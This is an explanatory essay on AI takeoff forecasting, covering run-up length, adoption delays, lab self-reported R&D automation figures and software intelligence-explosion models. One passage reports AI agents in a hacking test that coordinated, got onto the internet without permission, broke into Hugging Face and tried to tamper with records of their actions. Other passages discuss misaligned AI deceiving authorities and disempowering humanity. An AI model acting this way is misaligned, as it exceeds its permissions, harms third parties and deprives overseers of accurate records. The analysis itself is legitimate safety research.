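The gap affects when AGI arrives as well as how long the run-up lasts. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ effective FLOP. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, 20%-AI takes 10³⁴, so AI gives researchers little help until developers are close to AGI. With a gap of six, 20%-AI takes only 10³⁰. AI then speeds up research and attracts investment throughout the last millionfold increase in effective compute, so AGI arrives sooner even though the run-up is longer.

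In Davidson's experiments with the model, shortening the run-up from 20%-AI to 100%-AI by two years delays 100%-AI by three years, so 20%-AI arrives five years later. With the shorter run-up, people get five more years of fairly ordinary life, then less time to react.

This holds only when the difficulty of AGI stays the same. If AGI is easier to train, it usually arrives sooner and after a shorter run-up. Davidson's best-guess simulations reach 100%-AI in 2038 if AGI takes 10³³ FLOP and the gap is three, in 2044 with 10³⁶ and four, and in 2050 with 10³⁹ and six. So a forecast of early AGI implies a fast takeoff if the forecaster thinks AGI is easy to train, but not if they think AGI is hard to train and that useful AI will arrive early and help build it.

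Christiano says that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world *sooner*. Yudkowsky finds this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later date. Christiano's claim is right if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, but Yudkowsky is comparing forecasts by people who also disagree about that difficulty.

### A steep slope or a jump

AI can go from useful to AGI quickly while still passing through every stage in between. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares steep progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous from one millimetre to the next but still very steep. Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, and thinks 100-fold is possible. At 100-fold growth, closing a gap of two orders of magnitude would take one year.

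In a true jump, AI would go from limited ability to roughly human level with almost no time in between, so even a wide gap would give no protection. Davidson puts the chance of a large jump at only about 6%. He gives a 25% chance to a run-up of under a year, and would lower it to 15% if progress were perfectly continuous, so most of that 25% comes from steep but continuous progress.

Yudkowsky thinks jumps are much more likely. He accepts that weaker systems will come before AGI, but not that they must have a large effect. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans but have never done a tenth of what humans do, so a small change in design can evidently unlock a very wide range of abilities. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones but grows without outside help if each leads to 1.001. Similarly,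 two AI systems that look almost identical could differ in whether their self-improvement dies out or keeps growing.

Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build and nearly as useful. He treats nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. If a company could spend a given sum to train AI that could take over the world, another company could have spent half as much six months earlier on AI that merely transformed the economy, and made a fortune. Evolution never selected chimps for doing science or running businesses, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can. If general ability is what makes AI useful, they will look for it early and find a weak form of it first.

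Christiano explains why AI's history might differ from evolution's, but doesn't show that it will. Developers can only select for usefulness among the designs they have found, and general ability may come from a design they find late. Yudkowsky's human example shows that a large jump in usefulness is possible, but it is a single case, and evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness.

AI progress has looked continuous so far. AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and checkers. Davidson counts this as evidence for a slow takeoff, though he notes that the range included amateurs, that investment grew more slowly and that AI wasn't helping with the research. More recently, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how long a skilled person would need to do the software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli reports that this length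 has doubled every four to seven months.

Steady doubling is still fast. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working year requires about eight doublings, which would take two and a half to five years at METR's rates. The trend also doesn't test Yudkowsky's claim about effects. He argues that AI which designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval and production take most of the time, and that AI's influence could stay small until it could get around such obstacles. In that case, AI's effect on the world could jump even if its capability rose smoothly.

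## When laboratories run ahead of the economy

Even if the run-up to AGI lasts several years, the world could be largely unchanged when AGI arrives, because people may be slow to use the AI that comes before it. Davidson's model assumes no such delay, which is part of why its simulations show an early transformation.

Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. A capability first exists inside the company that developed it. It then becomes part of widely used products and workflows, and only later has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The delay occurs because a company may keep a finished system to itself for a while, and because customers need time after the release to build it into their work.

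### How much difference a delay makes

Suppose the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line from 20% to 100% over three years, and people start using AI for each task two years after AI becomes able to do it. When AGI arrives, AI is doing only the tasks it could do at the end of the first year, or 47% of the total. With a four-year delay, it is doing only the tasks it could do a year before 20%-AI, which is less than 20%.

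If the run-up lasts T years and the delay L is no longer than that, the general rule is:

share of tasks automated when AGI arrives = 100% − 80% × L/T

| Length of run-up | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | under 20% | under 20% |
| 3 years | 73% | 47% | under 20% |
| 6 years | 87% | 73% | 47% |
| 12 years | 93% | 87% | 73% |

The effect of a delay on the RAND claim depends on how long the delay is relative to the run-up. A four-year delay hardly affects the claim if the run-up lasts twelve years, but defeats it if the run-up lasts one.

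Davidson starts measuring takeoff at 20% partly because AI might already be having a roughly transformative impact by 50%. If 47% is close enough to 50%, then with his median run-up of three years, the claim still holds with a two-year delay but not with a four-year delay.

A fixed delay is crude, because some firms adopt a technology early and others wait years. Suppose the wait varies from task to task, with adoption equally likely at every moment. With a three-year run-up, AI is doing 54% of tasks when AGI arrives if the average wait is two years, and 34% if it is four. Early adopters make the most difference when the typical delay is long, so a long average wait doesn't rule out a large effect before AGI.

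Davidson forecasts that, if people stay in control of AI, its actual use will take about ten years to grow from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, compared with about three years for its capability. If actual use reaches 20% a year or two after 20%-AI and then grows steadily, AI will be doing about 28% to 35% of tasks when AGI arrives. By his conversion, that work is worth around $15 trillion a year.

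This seems to conflict with his view that AI may be able to kill everyone before it adds $10 trillion a year to output, but both can be true because AI might become that dangerous before it can do every task. He also gives about a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds even $3 trillion a year. He doesn't go higher because adding $3 trillion requires AI to do only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects AI to be capable of more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. So he thinks AI will probably have a noticeable economic effect before it becomes that dangerous, but he is much less sure about a very large one.

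Delays in adopting AI would also slow the approach to AGI somewhat, because output, and with it spending on computing, would rise later. This would give people a little more time to adopt the AI they have. But since Davidson expects only short delays in AI research, the feedback loop through better algorithms could keep running even if the rest of the economy hardly used AI.

### Whether better AI shortens the wait

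The case for long delays rests largely on history. In American manufacturing, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues draw this case partly from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread in a similar way. Regulators have to approve new uses, and firms have to reorganise and work out who is liable for mistakes. Changes to the physical world need robots and factories. Workers and voters may also resist, however capable the AI is.

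People who expect rapid adoption reply that AI, unlike electricity, could help install itself. Sarma and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the idea that very capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its deployment. Developers can also distribute software through the cloud almost instantly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sceptics answer that signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one.

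The reply has some merit, but it supports the RAND claim less than it first seems to, because it is mainly about AI at or beyond human level and the claim requires people to adopt *weaker* AI quickly. If AI becomes good at speeding up its own adoption only when it is close to AGI, most of the change will come at about the same time as AGI or later.

Adoption that speeds up in this way could even make the change more sudden. Suppose people take four years to start using AI for the tasks it can do at the beginning of a three-year run-up, and this wait falls steadily to one year for the last tasks it learns. AI learns the last tasks three years after the first, but people wait three years less to adopt them, so every task from 20% to 100% comes into use on the same day, one year after AGI. The effects arrive all at once even though capability rose gradually over three years. Real adoption would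 never line up so neatly, but the effects bunch together whenever the wait shrinks as AI improves.

Davidson allows for something similar. He expects human caution to make AI's impact grow more slowly than its capability, but thinks most of the impact might come quite suddenly once AI is superhuman. Such AI could speed up deployment or disempower the people who were holding it back. He also thinks competition could keep delays short in strategically important fields. An army might then adopt AI years before hospitals do, changing national security while most of the economy stayed the same.

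Whether AI could shorten a delay depends on its cause. If a firm is slow because nobody has worked out how to connect an AI system to its old software, better AI will help. If it is slow because the law requires a human signature or a union has negotiated limits on automation, better AI won't help until people change the rules.

### Kokotajlo's case against measuring output

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, argues that world output is a poor measure of both when AI will arrive and how fast takeoff is. He focuses instead on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would lead to both output growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities, and each after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to happen at about the same time has to explain why the abilities should be closely related and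 the delays about equal.

He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before the economy accelerates. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and people have to design new products and build factories. But a single AI system could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Military conquest can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Without conquering anything, misaligned AI might only have to persuade the authorities that a faulty safety method had worked, when many respected people already believed it had. Rival superpowers might also hoard their best AI instead of selling it, so output would not accelerate even though it could.

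A hypothetical case shows how Christiano's test could mislead. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is far too expensive to transform the economy, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output then rises gradually as costs fall, and doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This would count as a slow takeoff under the test, even though people had lost control before growth picked up.

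Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. The conquered peoples would have had no warning from output figures. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect. One difference is that the conquests took two centuries, so many societies had generations to see what was happening elsewhere.

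He shows that the order of events is uncertain, but not which order is more likely. Listing ways for danger to come first doesn't show that any of them is probable, and he acknowledges that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. Davidson's model can't resolve this either, because it can be used to estimate when AI could readily add $10 trillion a year to output, but not when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception.

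Kokotajlo would instead judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He would call it slower to the extent that there are smaller failures to learn from, there are many different AI systems, several projects lead the field, alarm is widespread and the world has already become strange. All of this could happen while output grows at its usual rate, so a world could be "substantially transformed" in a sense that matters for safety without meeting any of Davidson's economic thresholds.

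The Hugging Face incident of 2026 fits his idea of a smaller failure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its AI agents tests of hacking ability, which each agent was supposed to complete alone. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident was a clear warning that didn't depend on AI having transformed the economy.

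### *AI 2027* as an example

*AI 2027* imagines a takeoff in which one laboratory, the fictional American company OpenBrain, gets ahead of everyone else. In early 2026, AI assistants make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. By the end of that year, the stock market has risen 30% and junior programmers are struggling to find work. In January 2027, the company has a system that triples its rate of algorithmic progress, but keeps the system for internal use. By March, its AI is better at coding than the best humans.

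The public gets a cheaper version in July, and firms almost stop hiring programmers. By September, OpenBrain has AI that is better at AI research than any person, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. So far, most of the effects outside the company are on share prices, programmers' jobs and public opinion.

This is a middle case for the RAND claim. Ordinary people can tell that AI is important well before AI research takes off, so the world has changed, but the change is small compared with what is happening inside the company. The scenario also shows how a short release delay can become more serious. When the company makes a year of progress every week, a system that reaches the public two months after it is built is more than eight years behind at the earlier pace of progress. Someone looking only at released products would see the usual delay and not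 know how much the gap had grown.

A scenario is useful because it gives dates and quantities that people can compare with real ones, some of which AI companies have started to publish. It isn't evidence that events will happen as it describes.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic has built an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

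Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic is well past that threshold if AL3 counts as automation, but only about halfway there if AI has to lead.

The 26% is also close to a threshold in Davidson's simplified equations. Once AI does about a quarter of software research tasks, it contributes as much to the growth of research effort as hiring does. But his equations count only tasks that AI has taken over completely. Tasks at AL4 still take up some of a supervisor's time, so Anthropic's comparable figure must be lower than 26%.

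Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as a rating error, but the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

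OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported that its agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Cheap agents may do many tasks that nobody would have paid a researcher to do.

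Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and staff from both companies, say that AI now completes research tasks that take experts hours to days, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. They think the productivity gains haven't yet reached the level at which AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, though newer systems are probably getting close.

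None of these figures directly measures how much faster research is going. Sarma and colleagues warn that as research gets harder, a laboratory may need more automation just to keep its present pace. Speeding up one part of the work can also make another part the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. If writing code used to take half the time on a project, doing it instantly would make the whole project at most twice as fast.

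Researchers may not be good judges of their own speed-up either. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial from 2025 in which METR gave experienced programmers AI tools for work on open-source software. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today. Their misjudgement is more worrying, because companies still rely on staff surveys.

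METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes this criticism of a report that Anthropic published in February 2026. It adds that Anthropic's argument doesn't account for how AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic may therefore underestimate how soon partial automation could matter, even though its staff may overestimate how much AI helps them now.

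The most serious problem in judging whether laboratories are pulling ahead is that nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate a great deal of research before anyone outside noticed. Published figures might therefore be the last evidence to show that a company had secretly pulled far ahead. Chan and colleagues also say that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies should measure.

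### What has happened outside the laboratories

Evidence from the wider economy is thinner and mostly older. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the Danish labour market that found hardly any effect from AI through early 2024. In an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Managers who couldn't tell in advance which tasks GPT-4 would help with had a good reason to delay adopting it.

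Small economic effects at this stage are compatible with almost any forecast. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on training and reorganisation and see the benefits only later. Judged by its economic effects, electricity would have looked disappointing for decades, just like a technology that was never going to transform the economy.

AI revenue gives a rough upper limit on how much AI has changed the economy. At one point in 2026, Anthropic was earning $30 billion a year, only 0.03% of world output. If the whole industry was earning ten times that, customers would have had to gain about $17 for every dollar they spent for AI to add $5 trillion a year to output, Davidson's lowest threshold. Customers often gain more than they pay, but a ratio that high across the whole economy would be extraordinary. So AI had probably not reached even the lowest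 threshold by then, although its developers were already using it for most of their coding.

AI use is uneven too. The Anthropic Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, found more than 3,000 different work tasks in a sample of conversations, but the ten most common made up 24% of the sample. The most common tasks were mostly related to coding. In just over half of the conversations in Claude's own app, people were learning, getting feedback or working through something with Claude instead of handing over a task. Businesses that build Claude into their software mostly use it to automate tasks.

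These findings suggest that AI is spreading fastest in the kind of work that AI companies do themselves, as Davidson assumed when he made research tasks easier to automate than tasks in the general economy. Early adoption by programmers may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly schools, courts or building firms will adopt it.

### Measuring the delay

Sarma and colleagues report that people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capability and economic impact are tightly linked, while people who expect a rapid one think the link could break. A rising share of AI-led research alongside an ordinary economy doesn't show that the link has broken, because even a tight link can involve a delay. If the economy always follows the laboratories two years later, measurements taken during rapid progress will show a large gap between them.

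A better test is to follow the same kind of work in the laboratories and in the wider economy, and coding is the easiest to compare. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. This rough comparison suggests that in 2026 programmers in general were about where Anthropic had been in early 2025, a delay of roughly a year and a half.

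The true delay in coding is probably shorter. Claude Code is only one of several AI coding tools, so AI's total share of public code must be higher than 4.5%. The two figures also cover different kinds of code: one includes only approved code at a single company, while the other includes everything from major software to abandoned hobby projects. But most other work will take longer than coding, because a programmer can install a new tool in an afternoon and test what it produces, while a hospital can't. In the straight-line example with a three-year run-up, an 18-month delay in every field would leave AI doing 60% of tasks when AGI arrived.

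The future growth of AI's share of public code will be more informative than the present gap. If the share climbs as steeply as it did at Anthropic and passes 80% around the end of 2027, the delay is short and stable, at least for programmers. If it levels off far below 80% while AI takes over more and more research inside the companies, the case that laboratories will pull far ahead of the economy will be much stronger. The share might also rise faster than it did at Anthropic, which would suggest that better AI shortens the delay. Similar data on accounting, legal work or medicine would be even more useful, because those fields make up more of the economy and have more reasons to adopt AI slowly.

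## Why a gradual approach can still end in a rapid rise

Davidson's simulations stop at about the point where takeoff starts under Bostrom's definition. He thinks superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year, even if AI had already transformed the world gradually before reaching AGI. His reason is that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten, and software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year without it.

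This guess is consistent with his account of the run-up. Whether the world changes before AGI depends on how long the run-up lasts, how tightly the remaining human tasks limit output, and how quickly people adopt AI. How fast it changes afterward depends mostly on what happens to AI research once AI does all of it.

### From thousands of researchers to millions

AGI would give AI research a far larger workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate its size by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. The true number could be ten times higher or lower,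 and the estimate assumes that AGI costs about as much to run as today's models.

Twenty million researchers wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate each other's work and compete for chips to run experiments. But even if research went only ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year, as the Oxford researcher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

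Progress could also keep accelerating, because AI researchers would be improving the software they run on. Chan and colleagues model this with the same research equation as Davidson, in different letters:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. As before, λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way, while β (Davidson's 1−φ) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. If software becomes twice as efficient, for example, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives:

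growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress speeds up by itself. This is the returns condition, which is equivalent to r = λ/β being greater than 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.4, each doubling of effort produces more than enough new AI labour for the next doubling. If r is 0.8, it produces too little, and progress slows.

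Neither world output nor the deployment lag appears in these equations. Two laboratories with the same software and chips would therefore follow the same curve, even if one were in a transformed economy and the other in an ordinary one.

### Nine doublings in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which makes it about 370 times better. They round up to nine doublings and add the times together, counting the first as 1:

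1 + 0.763 + 0.763² + … + 0.763⁸ = (1 − 0.763⁹)/(1 − 0.763) ≈ 3.85

Nine doublings therefore take 3.85 times as long as the first, or 3.81 times if the ratio is rounded to 0.76, as Chan and colleagues do. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. All nine would then take about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

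The arithmetic is right, but a λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles progress. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same reduces the difference between λ and β from 0.39 to 0.28. Growth still accelerates, but more slowly, taking 12 doublings and about 23 months to become ten times faster.

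But the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden increase in staff. If AGI made research ten times faster on its first day, the 17 months would shrink to less than two. A single large training run takes longer than that, so the equation must be missing something.

It is also unclear how much more capable a 370-fold improvement would make AI. By Redwood Research's rough conversion, ten times the effective compute is worth one human standard deviation, so a 370-fold improvement is worth about 2.6. That is the difference between an average person and the best in 200. An AI that started at the level of an ordinary professional would become much more capable, but probably not superintelligent. In the model, though, the next 370-fold improvement takes less than two months.

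Software can improve rapidly after AGI even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. Suppose that r is 0.8 (with λ = 1 and β = 1.25), that software has been doubling once a year, and that AGI makes research ten times faster at first. Progress slows after that initial speedup, but software still becomes about 56 times better in the first year, which would have taken nearly six years at the old pace.

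### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, finds that software has probably improved faster. If so, the first AI able to do all AI research could produce much better systems within months, without more chips.

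Tadepalli collects this estimate and several others. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) studied computer vision in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied vision and language models. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess. The ranges given for these estimates don't all express uncertainty in the same way.

| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
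|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Software in several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency, four measures combined | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

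Most central estimates are above 1, as is the 1.25 that Davidson used in 2023. However, only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, so the evidence leans towards acceleration but is far from conclusive.

The answer also depends on how software progress is measured. Tadepalli estimates r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at leading laboratories, which is about 86% a year (compounded continuously). Efficiency grew 117% a year when measured by the computing needed to *run* AI at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which makes r about 1.4. Data on training language models give 99% a year, and data on image recognition give 92%. A fourth measure, which counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of computing, gives 9% a year and would make r about 0.1.

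The low figure matters because a software feedback loop would have to run on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates based on years when computing grew rapidly may therefore be too high. Still, 0.1 is surely too low, because a laboratory that already has enormous computers can use improvements that only work at that scale. It misses only the extra benefit of expanding further.

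Other biases have the opposite effect. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, or in the tools it uses. They may also undervalue greater ability, since one exceptional researcher may find things that no number of mediocre ones would. Ho and Whitfill's method of counting people who have published papers could bias r in either direction, because it is hard to know which neighbouring fields to include.

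Researchers mostly use these estimates to ask what would happen once AI does all the research, though AI never does all of it in Tadepalli's model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress if human staff and training compute stopped growing. Chan and colleagues cite this work for their judgement that it can't yet. A firmer answer would need data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which they don't publish.

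### A shortage of experiments

Millions of AI systems doing research would have to test their ideas on the chips that a few thousand human researchers use now. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to remain useful, the limited data available suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible. Better algorithms wouldn't change this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

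The obstacle would be smaller if small experiments could reliably predict what works at full scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and AI researchers might learn to do it better. But the value of some ideas is only apparent in large systems, and nobody has measured how much computing power for experiments is needed to make progress. This uncertainty matters at least as much as the value of r, because even an r of 1.4 would not produce a rapid rise if most of the new researchers were waiting for chips.

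Progress afterward could also be uneven, because training data is easier to generate in some fields than in others. In mathematics and coding, AI can produce its own attempts and check whether they work. In AI research, it can likewise test a change and see whether it helps. Biology, however, often needs slow and expensive laboratory work. AI might therefore become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses people at nearly everything. Under Bostrom's definition, this could count as a slow takeoff, even though it would be dangerous.

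### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Some research tasks may stay with people for a long time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, considers feedback through both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that growth could in principle explode even if these tasks remain bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. But nobody knows which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they will hold back the rest.

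Tadepalli studies the same problem inside AI research. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the equation combines. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can perform. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can perform.

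A software explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the same tasks, but people still limit progress on the rest of the project. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. In the long run, whichever improves more slowly determines how fast progress is.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Task lengths in METR's tests suggest that each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work people still do. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more computing, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are 1.07, much closer to the threshold of 1.

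In 200,000 simulations with different inputs, capability returns are above 1 in 85% and efficiency returns in 56%, but both are above 1 in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are weak and some cover different periods. The simulations are more useful for showing which input matters most, which is the speed of efficiency progress. Explosions occur in 85% of simulations where efficiency progress is in its fastest fifth, and in none where it is in its slowest fifth.

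In this model, people's share of research keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate without limit. The rapid rise could therefore begin before AGI. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient, which may understate how much a superhuman researcher would add.

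### Why the curve need not turn vertical

If Chan and colleagues' series of doublings continued forever, all of them together would take only 4.2 times as long as the first. Software would become infinitely good after 19 months, two months after growth became ten times faster. Economists and AI researchers don't take such infinities literally, but they often treat them as a sign that growth will be explosive. Ord shows that these infinities depend on an unrealistic assumption about time.

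The equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next. In reality, researchers have to find the improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time taken to go once around this loop the *generation time*. If T_n is the length of the nth trip and ΔA_n is the improvement it brings, his theorem is:

A becomes infinite by some finite date if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

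A finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, so for A to become infinite by a fixed date, AI would have to go around the loop infinitely many times before then. That is possible only if the trips get shorter quickly enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they take two years in total, and A becomes infinite even if each trip adds only the same small amount. But trips of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to unlimited time, so A never becomes infinite by a fixed date, however much each trip improves it.

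Retraining is an obvious reason why the loop can't keep getting shorter. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, each software doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Suppose instead that the laboratory can upgrade its AI researchers only once every three months, with everything else unchanged. With this fixed delay, the 370-fold improvement takes about 27 months instead of 17, and software never becomes infinitely good. Almost anyone would still call the growth explosive, because software is about 100 times better after two years and 290,000 times better after three.

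Laboratories may be able to shorten the delay. They can keep improving an existing model after its initial training instead of starting again, and Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms could make each training run faster. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a lot, but he doubts they could approach zero. An AI system can redesign the tools around it in seconds, but those changes would soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same.

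He therefore thinks that once progress feeds on itself strongly enough, the default is growth that is faster than exponential but never vertical. In one plausible sequence he describes, progress accelerates while AI shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI runs out of room to improve. The available data, chips or type of algorithm could make it level off well before any ultimate limit on intelligence. If that happens only a little above human level, the aftermath will be slow by Bostrom's definition even if r starts well above 1.

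Ord also shows that we can't tell from a few months of measurements how the process will end. If a measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth is accelerating, but continuing that pattern would never produce a vertical rise. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would show how much faster the loop could still become.

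### Four combinations

The run-up and the aftermath can each be slow or fast. In the table, a slow stage lasts several years or more and a fast one lasts about a year or less.

| | Slow aftermath | Fast aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Slow run-up | Wide effective FLOP gap and little room to expand the largest training run; then r below 1 with only a small initial speed-up, experiments that need ever more computing, or a low ceiling | Wide effective FLOP gap and little room to expand the largest training run; then a large AI workforce with r above 1, cheap experiments and a short generation time |
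| Fast run-up | Narrow effective FLOP gap that spending can cross quickly; then r below 1 with only a small initial speed-up, scarce chips for experiments, or a low ceiling | Narrow effective FLOP gap, or AI research that is much easier to automate than other work; then r above 1, cheap experiments and a short generation time |

The length of the run-up only weakly predicts the speed of the aftermath. In Davidson's sensitivity analysis, the two most important inputs for the run-up are the amount of training that AGI needs and the effective FLOP gap, and neither appears in the feedback equation. The returns to software research affect both stages, but they rank only fourth for the run-up. A fast run-up is therefore some evidence for a fast aftermath, but developers could also reach AGI quickly by spending heavily and then find further improvements hard to make, as in History B.

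The changes AI makes to the world before AGI arrives could speed up or slow down progress afterward. A richer economy can build more chips, which would allow more AGI researchers to run from the start and do more experiments. But years of AI-assisted research might already have made many of the easier discoveries, and governments that had watched AI change the economy might be more willing to restrict it.

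The step to AGI could also be small. In the earlier example with 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, most of the gain arrived before AI could do the last 10% of tasks if bottlenecks were weak, but not if they were tight. If AI research works the same way, it ends up equally fast in both cases, so weak bottlenecks would make the approach to AGI smoother without slowing the very rapid progress that follows.

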